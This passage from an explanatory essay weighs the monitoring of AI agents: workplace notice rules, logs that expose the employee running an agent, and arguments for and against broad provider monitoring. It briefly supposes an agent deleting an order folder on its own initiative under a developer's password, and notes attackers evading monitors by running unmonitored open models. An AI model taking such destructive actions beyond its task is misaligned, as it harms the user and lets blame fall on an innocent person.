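From December 2027, the AI Act will also require employers to inform workers before using a high-risk AI system on them. High-risk systems include those intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. An employer could argue that a misuse detector is meant to monitor agents, not staff, but the argument would be weak once a manager used its flags in a performance review. US law is more permissive, though New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring.

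Monitoring an agent closely also means monitoring the person who runs it. The log shows when the shop's developer started work, how long he took to answer a permission prompt, which tasks he couldn't do himself and what was open on his screen. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and agencies from four other countries published guidance advising organisations that adopt agents to establish "ongoing visibility", according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's text, and to keep human-readable logs of tool use, according to TechInformed. This is sensible security advice, but managers can just as easily use such logs to monitor their staff.

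The log may also attribute an action to the wrong party. If an agent deletes the order folder on its own initiative while using the developer's password, the shop's systems will record the deletion as his. The TechRadar article recommends giving every agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, which would separate the agent's actions from the employee's. Employers also need to treat a flag as a reason to ask questions, because most of the flagged sessions in Snowflake's review of its own staff were authorised work.

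### The case for broad monitoring

Victims often can't see the harm, as the Medicare case showed, so someone else has to be able to detect it. A provider that checks only single exchanges will miss schemes spread over many sessions or accounts. This gap in monitoring harms people outside the contract, who never had a chance to accept or refuse it.

Automated screening is less intrusive than it sounds because software can check a million sessions and show a person only a few of them. If a provider monitors only some customers or products, attackers move to the ones it doesn't monitor. A provider that keeps no records can't show that a ban was mistaken, find out what its own agents did, or give an outside auditor anything to test.

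### The case against broad monitoring

Almost everyone whose work a broad monitor reads has done nothing wrong, and false flags mostly affect people whose honest work looks suspicious. The monitor's records also outlast the provider's reason for collecting them. Thieves can steal them, courts can demand them and employers can use them to judge staff. People who know this may avoid asking an agent about an illness, a legal problem or their employer's misconduct.

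Broad monitoring intrudes on users, and its benefit is less certain. Providers publish few figures on how much harm it prevents, and determined attackers can avoid it by running an open model that nobody monitors, which leaves law-abiding users under the closest watch. Sandboxes, narrow permissions and confirmation before risky actions can prevent a lot of damage without recording everyone's work. A provider can scan millions of private messages under terms it wrote itself, while police usually need a judge's approval to read them.
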